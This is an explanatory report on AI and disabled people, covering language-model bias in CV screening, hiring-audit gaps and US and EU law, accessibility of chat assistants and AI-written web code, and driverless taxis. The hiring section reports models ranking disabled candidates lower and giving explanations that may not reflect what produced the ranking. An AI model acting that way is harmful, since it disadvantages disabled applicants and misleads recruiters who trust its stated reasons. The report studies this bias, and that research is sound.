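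The researchers asked GPT-4 to compare each enhanced CV with the plain one for a real research job at a large software company, ten times per pair. They repeated the test with a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people and apply principles of inclusion and disability justice. The enhanced CV contained everything in the plain one plus four honours, so it should have come first every time.

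| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first with added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blind | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deaf | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All six | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

GPT-4's explanations for its rankings treated the disability awards as diversity work and counted that against the candidate. They described the research in the cerebral palsy version as too narrow, though the research entries were the same as in the plain CV. They described the autism version as showing less evidence of leadership, though it listed one more leadership award. The word "commendable" appeared 30 times in the comments on the enhanced CVs and never in the comments on the plain one. A model generates such explanations the same way it generates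 any other text, so they may not reflect what produced the ranking, but a busy recruiter could still find them persuasive.

Glazko and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 penalised any extra award, and found that it did not penalise those unrelated to disability. But they used only one CV and one job, and GPT-4 failed to call a tie in three of ten comparisons of two identical CVs. The added instructions produced statistically significant improvements only for "deaf" and "disability". They produced no improvement for "depression", and the researchers warn against treating them as a complete solution.

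Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions against race and sex bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer and the job. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites this as another reason for caution.

### Newer models

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested five language models smaller than GPT-4 on otherwise identical candidates who gave different answers to an optional disability question. The models consistently preferred candidates who said they had no disability. They also chose candidates who declined to answer less often than those who answered "no". An employer could withhold the answer from the screening model, but the model would still see awards and employment gaps that may suggest a disability.

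Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) ran the largest test so far, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They gave 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70,800 pairs of résumés each, for jobs in 177 occupations. Every résumé stated the person's sex, race and whether they reported a disability. The 20 models that had been through alignment, the later training that fits a model to human preferences, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified others. This means that a disabled candidate would be chosen over an otherwise identical one about 48 times in 100. The same models chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

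Human employers did far worse in earlier experiments with matched applications, giving disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough because choosing between two résumés differs from deciding whom to call back, but it suggests that a model could be fairer than the recruiter it replaces. However, Wang, Shen and Thaler point out that discrimination by people is concentrated in a minority of firms. An applicant turned down by one recruiter can try another, but many employers may use the same model.

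The newer figure of 6% is an average across models, some of which favoured disabled candidates. It is also based on the word "disability". In the GPT-4 experiment, résumés with that word did much better than those with "autism" or "deaf", so the 6% may understate the penalty for particular conditions.

Alignment more than doubled the penalty across the ten aligned models that could be compared with their pre-alignment versions. The researchers looked for the cause in the safety training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish all of its training data. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This is a plausible but unproven cause, because Olmo 3 is only one family of models. Alignment also introduced a penalty for résumés with no work experience, which was largest for disabled candidates.

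Using a second model to look for prejudice in the first model's reasons is not a simple solution either. *ABLEIST* (2025), a study of hiring conversations, found that models that reasoned at length were somewhat worse than GPT-5's ordinary chat version at labelling covert bias against disabled people.

### Why bias audits miss disability

Audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates. The auditor divides one group's rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and US regulators have long treated a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.9, which looks acceptable. Now suppose two of the men and two of the women are deaf, and the tool rejected all four because it couldn't transcribe their answers. If it had passed one deaf man and one deaf woman, the ratio would have been 46 to 51, still about 0.9, so comparing men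 with women would not reveal the problem.

Adding a row for disability to a hiring tool's bias audit would help less than it seems. US law generally bars employers from asking about disability before a job offer, so they seldom know which applicants to count. Applicants whose screen readers don't work with the test get no score, so they are missing from the data.

A supplier can check for unequal results more effectively by recording who asked for an adjustment. Glazko and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Kassir and colleagues analysed about 400,000 people who took an interactive hiring test. They compared applicants who had used settings for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with everyone else, and found that their measures against unequal results worked. The method suits common conditions and applicants willing to ask for an adjustment.

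The ADA forbids selection criteria that screen out "an individual with a disability", unless the employer shows they are related to the job and necessary for the business. One deaf applicant screened out because of an unusable transcript may be enough to violate this rule, even if the tool's overall selection rates look fair. Checking for this means having people take the test with a screen reader, with captions or with impaired speech, and asking whether each score measures something the job requires.

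Academic audits also rarely test for disability. Keita and colleagues list nine earlier studies of language models in hiring, and only the University of Washington experiment varied disability. Their own test, published in November 2026, covers sex and race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which compares 14 models, covers the same two characteristics. It found that GPT-3.5 favoured white and male applicants, while newer models tended the other way or showed no gap. An audit can therefore go out of date when the supplier changes the model, even for the groups it covers.

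### US rules on hiring software

No federal statute specifically covers AI in hiring, so disabled applicants rely on the ADA. In 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software. It warned employers that a supplier who calls a tool "bias-free" usually means free of race and sex bias, and that avoiding disability discrimination takes different steps. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. That April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting the plaintiff in the Workday case, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

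Neither change amended the ADA. Employers still have to provide reasonable accommodations and justify tests that screen disabled people out, and applicants can still sue. But applicants have lost an official explanation of how the rules apply to software, and probably some of the government's help in enforcing them.

Several states and New York City have rules of their own.

| Rule | In force since | What it requires |
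|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI video interviews | 2020 | Notice, an explanation and consent before AI analyses a recording; some employers must report applicants' race and ethnicity |
| New York City Local Law 144 | 2023 | A yearly independent audit by sex and race |
| California's civil rights regulations | October 2025 | Apply discrimination law, including disability law, to automated decisions |
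| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | January 2026 | Bars AI use with a discriminatory effect on protected groups, including disabled people; notice to applicants |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | October 2026 | Employers may not use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim |

The two rules that require figures, New York City's audit rule and Illinois's reporting rule, do not require figures on disability. Mills reports that New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but in December 2025 the state comptroller found weaknesses in how the city enforced the law.

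California's regulations come closest to addressing the problems disabled applicants describe. They state that software that measures reaction time, or analyses a person's voice or facial expression, may discriminate against people with disabilities, and that an employer may have to offer an accommodation. An applicant like D.K. could use them to argue for a human captioner, but she would still have to ask for one before the interview and challenge a refusal herself.

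## Chat assistants and websites written by AI

ChatGPT, which some recruiters use to rank résumés, is also one of the most widely used general-purpose AI products. A blind person may be unable to use the chat window of an assistant like it, and a website built with an assistant's help may be unusable for disabled visitors. Many disabled people nevertheless rely on these assistants to read, write and plan.

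### What a screen reader needs from a chat window

Screen reader users hear a chat assistant's page one element at a time and move around it with the keyboard, so the page's code has to supply what sighted users learn from the layout, such as where to type, where the reply is and which icon attaches a file. Every button needs a text label, and every control must work from the keyboard. The code also has to mark the reply so that the screen reader announces it, because it appears in a part of the page that the user isn't reading at that moment.

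Replies are the hardest part of a chat assistant to make work with a screen reader, because assistants write them a few words at a time. If the code doesn't mark the reply area as one that changes, the user hears nothing and has to go looking for the answer. If the code marks it carelessly, the screen reader may read out each fragment as it arrives. A better design announces that the assistant is working, then the finished reply, and gives each reply a heading so that the user can jump between replies. Silktide's *AI chatbots are inaccessible*, a blog post from a software vendor, adds that screen reader users learn a page's layout once and then navigate by its landmarks, which works badly in a window that keeps changing.

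*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) audited the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Three blind experts, one of them an author, used the screen reader JAWS to write a prompt, ask a follow-up question and copy a reply into another document. Two sighted experts inspected the code. Every control worked from the keyboard, but the experts had difficulties with all four tools. Most of the sites had form controls without labels, and all made little use of headings. In ChatGPT the cursor started in the text box, but JAWS announced only "Edit" unless the user asked for the whole line. The upload button appeared twice, once without a label. All three blind experts had used screen readers for more than 20 years, so a newer user would probably have struggled more.

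Automated checks gave better results. Google's Lighthouse tool scored all four sites above 90%. The literature review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) covers another study, in which the checker WAVE found three errors in ChatGPT and three in Copilot. WAVE finds more than 50 on the average popular home page. But these checkers examine a page's code without opening a menu and trying to choose something from it.

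In July 2026, blind users reported problems with ChatGPT's menu for deep research, web search and image creation. Darren12 (2026), in *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, a thread on AppleVis, wrote that the menu no longer worked properly on ChatGPT's website with NVDA, a free screen reader. NVDA read the options as plain text, and pressing Enter often switched on the microphone instead. Other users confirmed the fault. Some got round it with a command that imitates a mouse click, but in the Windows app the screen reader could not detect the menu. Nobody in the thread had reported a fix by 22 July.

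In December 2023, an update to ChatGPT's iPhone app made VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, say "close menu" wherever the user touched the screen, according to Justin_B (2023) in *ChatGPT iOS app almost totally inaccessible with latest update*. Users on OpenAI's own forum then thanked the company for fixing the fault quickly (*ChatGPT iOS app no longer accessible for blind users with latest update*). These are users' reports and not audits, but a single audit could miss such a fault, because an assistant that passes today can fail after the next update, and its makers update it often.

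Erik Kroes, an accessibility consultant, accuses AI companies of using disabled people to promote their technology while neglecting the accessibility of their assistants. In *Accessibility and AI*, Kroes (2026) writes that no roadmap from a big model maker mentions accessibility. Google (2025) did test Gemini's website by hand, with automated tools and with the screen reader NVDA, and published an accessibility report that December. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a screen reader mode in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that turns menus into numbered lists and rings a bell when the program needs the user's attention, but users have to know about the mode and switch it on. Neither the report nor the mode is a plan that users could hold a company to, so Kroes's criticism has some merit.

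### A button that works only with a mouse

A coding model learns from public code and web pages by predicting what comes next. Most of those pages have accessibility faults, so the likeliest continuation often has them too. Gorla (2026), in *Accessibility in the age of AI*, gives this as the reason models reproduce the faults. The most familiar example is a "button" that is only a styled box:

```html
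<div class="button" onclick="addToBasket()">Add to basket</div>
```

With a mouse it works perfectly. Someone who moves through the page with the Tab key skips straight past it, because browsers do not treat a plain box as a control. A screen reader reads the words but doesn't announce a button. The correct version is hardly any longer:

```html
<button type="button" onclick="addToBasket()">Add to basket</button>
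```

The browser now lets the user reach the button with Tab and press it with Enter or the space bar, and tells the screen reader that it is a button. A developer could keep the box and add each of these behaviours by hand, but could easily forget one. If the developer adds only the label that identifies the box as a button, a blind visitor will hear "button" and press Enter, and nothing will happen.

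Both versions look the same once styled, so a developer who tests with a mouse has no reason to notice the difference. Neither does someone without coding skills who asks an AI tool to build a whole site, a practice known as vibe coding.

### With and without instructions

Accessibility faults turn up in nearly every test of pages that AI wrote without special instructions. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (Amado-Salvatierra, 2026) cites a study by Aljedaani and colleagues that found problems in 74 of 88 websites written by ChatGPT. *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a case study, examined a single page produced by ChatGPT. Visitors could not fully navigate the page from the keyboard, the text had too little contrast with its background, and there was no way to skip past a moving carousel.

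AI site builders have the same weakness, and their customers are the least able to correct it. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* reports that researchers who tried Dorik, Relume and Wix with a screen reader rated only Relume even partially accessible. All three had many unlabelled buttons.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* describes the largest experiment. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote 32 pages or components five times without guidance on accessibility, producing 1,280 samples. The researchers repeated the exercise with short instructions, and then with a "skill", a reusable package of guidance that the model consults while it works.

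| Guidance | Samples that passed every check | Average input per sample, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 70,000 |
| Minimal instructions | 37% | 78,000 |
| Basic instructions | 60% | 105,000 |
| Skill, first draft | 82% | 187,000 |
| Skill, after a review | 86% | 383,000 |

The basic instructions made pages five times as likely to pass and added about 50% to the input tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. Without guidance, the best model passed 25% of the time and the worst 3%. The small GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.5, so a model's general ability appears to be a poor guide to the accessibility of its pages.

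The models could write accessible code but usually didn't unless someone asked. This fits the training-data explanation, though training data isn't the only cause. Low contrast made up 89% of the faults found by the general checker that Microsoft used, and a model that writes colour codes without access to an image of the finished page can easily get contrast wrong. In support of this, Amado-Salvatierra cites Ahmed and colleagues, who found that giving GPT-4o screenshots improved its reasoning about contrast.

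Keyboard control may now be a smaller problem than it was in early 2025. In Microsoft's test of a group of checkboxes, the space bar worked in 36 of 40 samples. But 28 had no label for the group, so a blind visitor could tick "Tuesday" without hearing whether it was a delivery day or a collection day.

Even when 86% of pages pass, a shopper who needs five pages to place an order has only a 47% chance that all five pass (0.86⁵), assuming each passes independently. With the basic instructions, the chance is 8%. Microsoft also warns that its checks cover only a subset of WCAG, so a page that passes may still not work for a real user.

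Other studies found similar results, but their evidence is weaker. Amado-Salvatierra asked one model for teaching materials, including documents, slides and video, and scored them against a list of WCAG criteria. The average score was 24.2% with an everyday prompt and 96.7% with a prompt that included WCAG criteria. Each prompt was tested on only one item of each type, one person did the scoring, and materials would be expected to score well when the prompt contains the marking scheme. *AIMAC*, a benchmark of 37 models, found that accessible code need not be expensive. GPT 5.2 Pro did best at $95.45 a run, but GPT 5.2 Codex came close at $1.94.

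AI is also good at fixing errors that someone has already found. In a study covered by *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility*, ChatGPT corrected 37 of 39 known errors on two airlines' websites. These corrections change the site's own code, so they avoid the main weakness of overlays such as accessWidget, but someone still has to find the errors and check the fixes.

### The 2026 survey of a million home pages

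Every February, WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, runs its WAVE checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. The 2026 results were worse than the previous year's, which *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (WebAIM, 2026) calls a significant setback. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) gives the details, and WebAIM (2025) has the earlier figures.

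| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home pages with detectable WCAG failures | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Detected errors per page | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements (calculated) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Gorla thinks the rapid adoption of AI probably contributed to the setback, and the web agency Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* lists vibe coding among the causes. The survey can't confirm this because it doesn't record who or what wrote a page. The 2026 figures are almost the same as those for 2024, so part of the change may be that 2025 was an unusually good year.

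Pages have mostly got bigger. Lancaster and Cutmore report that the number of elements grew 22.5% in one year, but that figure is the growth since 2024. Errors per element fell, though WebAIM warns against relying on that measure because developers can lower it by adding empty containers. AI may have contributed indirectly by making it easier to add more to a page. The strongest argument against blaming AI for most of the problem is that the same six faults, such as low contrast and missing labels, have topped the list for seven years. They account for 96% of detected errors, and people were making them long before coding models existed.

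### Who is responsible inside an AI company

For *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there*, Moharana and colleagues interviewed 25 people who build or review AI products at one large technology company. The researchers don't name the company, but all six worked there and five list Google as their affiliation.

The company's accessibility guidelines were detailed and covered faults in ordinary software, such as missing captions. Its responsible AI guidelines were broader, changed often and covered harmful output. Neither set covered problems that involved both AI and disability. One safety analyst said that tests covered gender, race and religion, "but we never focused on disability". Another admitted that for some recent launches, reviewers had not told teams to make sure the product worked with a screen reader.

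It was also unclear who should pay for a repair. One team might build the model, another the product and a third the device, and a manager compared accessibility faults to a hot potato passed between them. Teams lost experts they had relied on when companies reorganised or laid off staff. A voice product was close to launch without the captions its company required, because nobody on the team was responsible for accessibility. One manager took on that job informally for six months before the company created a position.

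Disabled people seldom took part in testing. One team aimed for 10% of participants to have a disability of any kind, which meant two people in a study of 20. A data scientist found recordings that the software could not make out. A colleague said they probably came from people with speech disabilities, and the data scientist left them out of the analysis. Another interviewee pointed out that people who can't use a voice product also can't complain through it.

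These accounts come from one company, usually from a single member of each team, and the researchers recruited participants partly through accessibility discussion groups. The accounts do not explain what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, but they make it easier to understand how a company with written accessibility rules can still release a product that breaks them.

### The same assistants as aids

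Disabled people also use these assistants in ways their makers did not plan. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, participants in its 2025 survey used mainstream AI to turn images or audio into text, to help with writing, and to plan, start and keep track of tasks (executive functioning). Some found the AI more patient than a human helper in learning or therapy. They still relied on people to check its output, as they did with image descriptions.

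*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission by accessibility researchers to the White House, summarizes several smaller studies. Blind people used AI for tiring tasks and for help with things like choosing clothes. People who communicate through a device because they cannot rely on speech found AI helpful for entering text. For neurodivergent users, AI both helped with and complicated tasks such as managing emotions and adapting how they spoke to different people. Much of this evidence comes from interviews and first-person accounts. It shows that the tools are useful to the people who chose them, but not how often the help was correct.

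Accuracy matters most for simplified text. If an assistant shortens "You need not reply unless your circumstances have changed" to "You need not reply", the new sentence is easier to read but wrong for anyone who has moved house. People who need the simpler version may be unable to check it against the original. The submission warns about such discrepancies, and about assistants that remove a writer's own way of expressing themselves.

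AI could also help people use inaccessible websites. Leporini and colleagues describe a system by Ghosh and others that carries out screen reader commands on request, so a user can ask for an option instead of working through a drop-down menu. Apple (2026) announced a similar feature in May for VoiceOver and for Voice Control, which lets people operate a device by speech. An AI agent goes further and does the whole task. An agent that works from a picture of the screen could click the faulty basket button in the example above, since it looks like any other button, but one that works from the page's code may fail because of the same missing labels that stop a screen reader.

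Few published studies have tested agents with disabled users, so the benefits are still largely unproven. A user must be able to start the agent and check what it did, but the people who would gain most from one may currently be unable to open it. Darren12 could not reliably reach ChatGPT's agent mode, among other features, with NVDA. iAccessibility's *Accessibility Review of OpenAI’s New Atlas Browser on Mac* describes great potential in a browser with ChatGPT built in, but reports unlabelled buttons and meaningless image descriptions that made it hard for blind people to use.

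### The postponed US deadline

In April 2024 the US Justice Department adopted a rule under the ADA for the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments, including public schools and universities. With some exceptions, these sites and apps must meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The rule also applies to those a government provides "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so it covers a chatbot that a city buys from a supplier.

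Larger state and local governments had until 24 April 2026 to comply with the Department of Justice's web accessibility rule. Four days before that deadline, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments of all sizes another year.

| Who | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serving 50,000 people or more | 24 April 2026 | 26 April 2027 |
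| Smaller governments and special districts | 26 April 2027 | 26 April 2028 |

The department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. Universities and school districts had asked for more time. One congressman argued that generative AI could not reliably repair science and mathematics materials at scale. Disability and accessibility organisations objected that the ADA had long required access and that many colleges had already taken meaningful steps to comply. The department answered that without a delay, governments would face lawsuits over a standard they could not yet meet.

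The wait affects disabled students and residents, since the department's main argument in 2024 for keeping the original dates was that later ones would shut people out of public services. The general duty not to discriminate still applies in the meantime. The law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA* (2026) notes that only the dates changed, but that the department intends to review the requirements, so they could change before anyone has to meet them.

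Private companies have no equivalent federal rule. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) mentions a possible rule proposal for businesses open to the public. For now, those businesses face lawsuits under the ADA's general terms.

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a 2019 EU directive, covers private companies. Since 28 June 2025 it has applied to certain consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, online shops, consumer banking and e-books. Service companies with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt. Other service companies may keep using some older equipment until June 2030, and contracts they signed before the start date can run for up to five years. According to the HTTP Archive, which surveys millions of websites, sites and apps have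 to meet the standard EN 301 549, which refers to WCAG.

It is too early to tell whether the Act is working. The WebAIM survey took place eight months after the Act took effect, but it covers websites worldwide, many of which have no customers in the EU.

### Are a chatbot's answers covered?

Neither law has a provision written for chatbots, so how they apply depends on who offers the chatbot and what is wrong with the reply. A city's chatbot is part of its website, so the chat window and the replies as they appear on the page will probably have to meet WCAG from the city's compliance deadline. A chart in a reply would need a text alternative, and a table would need proper headers. The same should apply to an assistant that a public university licenses for its students.

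At level AA, WCAG doesn't require a chat assistant's replies to be correct or easy to read. Moharana and colleagues observe that WCAG offers no guidance on what models produce, including prejudiced statements about disabled people.

Under the European Accessibility Act, the page where a consumer buys a subscription to an assistant is an online shop and has to be accessible. It is less clear whether the assistant itself is one of the services the Act lists. A bank's chatbot fits more easily, as part of a banking service. The Act also requires information about consumer banking to be no harder than B2 (upper-intermediate) on the European scale for language learners. On a natural reading, a bank whose chatbot explains an overdraft in dense legal language would break that rule even if every button in the chat window had a label.

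The duties for ordinary websites fall on the organisation that publishes the page, regardless of who or what wrote the code. A council that publishes an AI-written form with an unlabelled field is responsible for that fault, and neither law requires the maker of the coding model to change what the model produces by default.

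## Driverless taxis, disabled riders and pedestrians

A driverless taxi is a general-purpose system, like a chat assistant, but it also affects people who never chose to use it. Disabled riders have to find the car, board it, direct it and get out safely, while disabled pedestrians depend on its software to detect them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Waymo, Google's sister company, is the largest operator.

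### What blind riders reported

In the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey of AI users, 74% of blind and low-vision respondents thought it important that companies develop driverless cars, compared with 41% of sighted respondents (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026, *Navigating Toward AI*). Most of the blind and low-vision respondents had a practical reason to want them, since 83% did not drive.

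Of the 1,735 people surveyed, 165 had ridden in a self-driving car, and 35 of those riders were blind or had low vision. Seventeen of the 35 (49%) called the ride fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. The gap is statistically significant, but the sample is so small that the true figure for blind and low-vision riders could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly two-thirds. About 41% of the 165 riders had been in a self-driving Tesla. Tesla's system for private cars still required a person at the wheel in 2025, so some of these rides probably had a driver.

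Blind riders complained mostly about the start and end of the trip. They had trouble finding the car, which made no sound they could walk towards, and knowing whether it was safe to get out. One rider had to set the destination by placing a pin on a map, or the car might stop some way off. Another had been dropped in the wrong place many times, and complaining had changed nothing. A blind passenger left fifty metres from an entrance may not know which way to walk.

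Waymo now has features that address several of these problems. According to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, the app works with screen readers and uses sound and vibration to give walking directions to the car, and from the car to the destination. Riders can make the car play a melody or honk, choose more detailed spoken announcements, and ask to be picked up on their own side of the street. For deaf riders, the car's screens display its spoken announcements. The survey closed in October 2025 and covered several makes of car, so it can't show how well these features work today.

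Disabled riders were also more likely to say they could not afford another trip (22%, compared with 14% of nondisabled riders). The sample was unusually well educated and mostly employed, so the share of all disabled people who could not afford one is probably higher.

### What a driver does, for good and ill

Many blind people are drawn to driverless taxis because they have no driver. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who told a hearing in Washington DC in July 2026 that she "experienced freedom" on her first driverless ride. Stanley has a guide dog, and human drivers have often refused to take it. Another guide-dog user at the hearing estimated that Uber and Lyft drivers refuse about half the time. In an online survey from 2023 and 2024, cited by Kagan-Kans, 73% of ride-hailing customers with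 guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those who used a cane or a sighted guide. These accounts are self-reported, but they are consistent with the federal government's case against Uber.

A good driver also helps in ways that no car does yet, such as spotting the passenger, folding a walker into the boot and offering an arm to the door. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, Lyft agreed to require its drivers to help stow folding wheelchairs unless they are physically unable to. A driverless car has nobody on board to do this. Waymo's support staff can direct a lost rider by phone, but they can't load a wheelchair remotely.

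Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo driverless cars stalled in the streets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company revealed little about it at a regulator's meeting the following month. Passengers who are blind or can't walk far may have to stay in a stalled car until help arrives, while most others can get out and walk.

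Whether a driverless taxi increases a disabled person's independence depends on what they need from a driver. A confident traveller with a guide dog no longer risks being turned away by a driver, but somebody with poor balance or dementia may lose the help that made the trip possible.

### Wheelchair users still ride with a driver

Waymo's driverless cars cannot carry a person seated in a wheelchair. Its wheelchair-accessible rides use vans driven by people. According to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles can order a van in the app, riders in Phoenix have to contact support, and riders in Las Vegas get the phone numbers of three cab companies.

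Waymo's page gives no waiting times. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, California requires operators to report how many accessible rides people requested and how many went unfulfilled. But operators claim confidentiality for much of what they file, and the public versions are heavily redacted. Without waiting times, nobody outside the company can tell whether the human-driven service is a fair substitute.

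The survey's 49% and 75% figures leave out most wheelchair users, because it put the question only to people who had already ridden in a driverless taxi. Of the 159 respondents with physical disabilities, nine (6%) had done so, compared with 11% of nondisabled people. At the nondisabled rate, 17 would have, a difference of only eight people that chance could partly explain. But the design of the cars fits Heydarian and colleagues' explanation that many respondents with physical disabilities could not get in.

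Boarding is hard to automate. Suppose a car's floor is 30 centimetres above the road and its ramp reaches out 1.2 metres. From the road, the ramp rises one in four, which is dangerously steep. From a kerb 15 centimetres high, it rises one in eight, so the car has to stop in exactly the right place. A wheelchair user who had tried a demonstration vehicle with a ramp made the same point in the survey.

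Next, the wheelchair has to be fastened to the floor, a job that drivers do now. Wheelchairs differ in frame and size, so an automatic system would need to recognise the type. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, tested image models on 467 photos of wheelchairs. Convolutional networks, a standard type of image model, did well on clear photos but much worse on heavily blurred ones.

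Waymo blames car makers for its lack of wheelchair-accessible driverless taxis. Its representative told the Washington hearing that the company does not build vehicles, according to NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*, and it says it has found no electric model that both takes wheelchairs and suits its equipment. Batteries under the floor do get in the way of ramps. But Streetsblog (2026) points out that Amazon's Zoox designed its own vehicle from scratch, and it can't accommodate wheelchairs either. Tesla told the same hearing that it was trying to develop an accessible driverless vehicle, but it has announced no date.

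### What US law requires of the ride

The ADA prohibits transport companies from refusing disabled people or giving them unequal service, and requires the companies to make reasonable changes to their policies. It does not require any company to buy accessible cars. The Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026) identifies three cases about wheelchair-accessible vehicles that went to trial against Uber or Lyft, and the companies won all three. The courts found that none of the plaintiffs' proposals would have produced a meaningful service at a reasonable cost. One judge held that plaintiffs must propose a concrete change and cannot ask a company to experiment until something works.

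These rulings would probably help a driverless operator. A plaintiff who demands an accessible driverless car is asking for something nobody sells yet. A demand for faster service from human-driven vans is more concrete, but the plaintiff would still have to show that the improvement was worth the cost. However, an operator that runs its own fleet would find it harder to argue that it is a technology company and not in the transport business, an argument Uber has already made without success.

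The main federal action of 2025 and 2026 concerns human drivers. In *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, filed on 11 September 2025, the Department of Justice accuses Uber of routinely refusing people with service animals or folding wheelchairs and of charging them improper fees. In March 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the suit. If the government wins, the ruling could improve human-driven rides for blind customers who now prefer driverless cars.

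A Nevada rule specific to driverless fleets requires an operator without an accessible vehicle to direct the passenger to an accessible alternative, "if available". On 21 August 2026 the state's transport regulator allowed Waymo to run up to 1,000 cars for a year. Kelsey Brickl, a disability rights advocate who uses a 388-pound power wheelchair, petitioned the regulator to halt the rollout until Waymo explained how it would serve people like her. The regulator replied that someone who was not a party to the case could only go to court, Girnus (2026) reports in *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*. Waymo said it would comply with Nevada's requirements.

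A list of cab companies may be enough to satisfy that rule, but it doesn't guarantee a ride. When a hotel tried to book Brickl's airport transfer, one private company quoted $373 each way and another could not take a wheelchair heavier than 300 pounds.

Washington DC's council is considering a bill to allow driverless taxis from 2028, and disabled people disagreed about it at a July hearing. Several blind witnesses wanted the cars soon. Some wheelchair users wanted to keep them out until an accessible model was ready. They said accessible taxi service had declined since the city let Uber and Lyft in without requiring accessible vehicles. The American Foundation for the Blind (2026) urged the council to write accessibility requirements into the law. The council has put off the decision until 2027.

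Banning driverless taxis until accessible ones exist would keep blind people waiting for years, while an unconditional permit would remove much of the pressure to build accessible ones. A city could allow the taxis on condition that the operator provides human-driven accessible vans with an average wait no longer than the taxis', publishes those waiting times and meets a deadline for an accessible driverless vehicle. The cost of the vans would give the operator a financial reason to replace them.

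In the survey, 92% of disabled respondents called good public transport extremely important, compared with 22% for driverless cars. *Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people* (Giles, 2026) reports that disabled campaigners in London, where the authorities have approved trials, call the technology a diversion from making public transport accessible.

### How a car can miss a wheelchair user

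A detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in a camera image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. It learns from images that people have labelled by hand. Other software discards boxes with scores below a threshold, links the rest from one frame to the next and predicts where each person will be in a few seconds.

Two of these steps can fail for wheelchair users. A seated person is lower and has a different outline from someone walking, so a detector trained on few wheelchair users may give a score of, for example, 0.35. If the threshold is 0.5, the software discards the detection. Engineers could lower the threshold, but the car would then brake more often for bins and posters.

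The second problem is predicting how fast a person will move. Suppose the car detects someone in a power chair but expects them to move at a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, when the chair is travelling at 2.5. After three seconds the chair has gone 7.5 metres instead of the predicted 4.2, an error of about the width of a traffic lane.

More training images would help driverless cars recognise wheelchair users, but wheelchair users are rare in recorded traffic. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces a simulator that generates such images. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) notes that the main public driving datasets, including Waymo's, do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from others, so researchers who rely on those labels cannot calculate a separate error rate for them.

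### Tests by mobility aid

In an often repeated story, a driverless car's software runs over a woman in simulation as she pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and after training on more wheelchair users it does so with greater confidence. The failure is plausible, because software that expects people to move the way they face would predict the wrong direction. But people usually tell the story without naming the model or dataset or giving the number of trials, so nobody can check it, and it should not count as a measurement.

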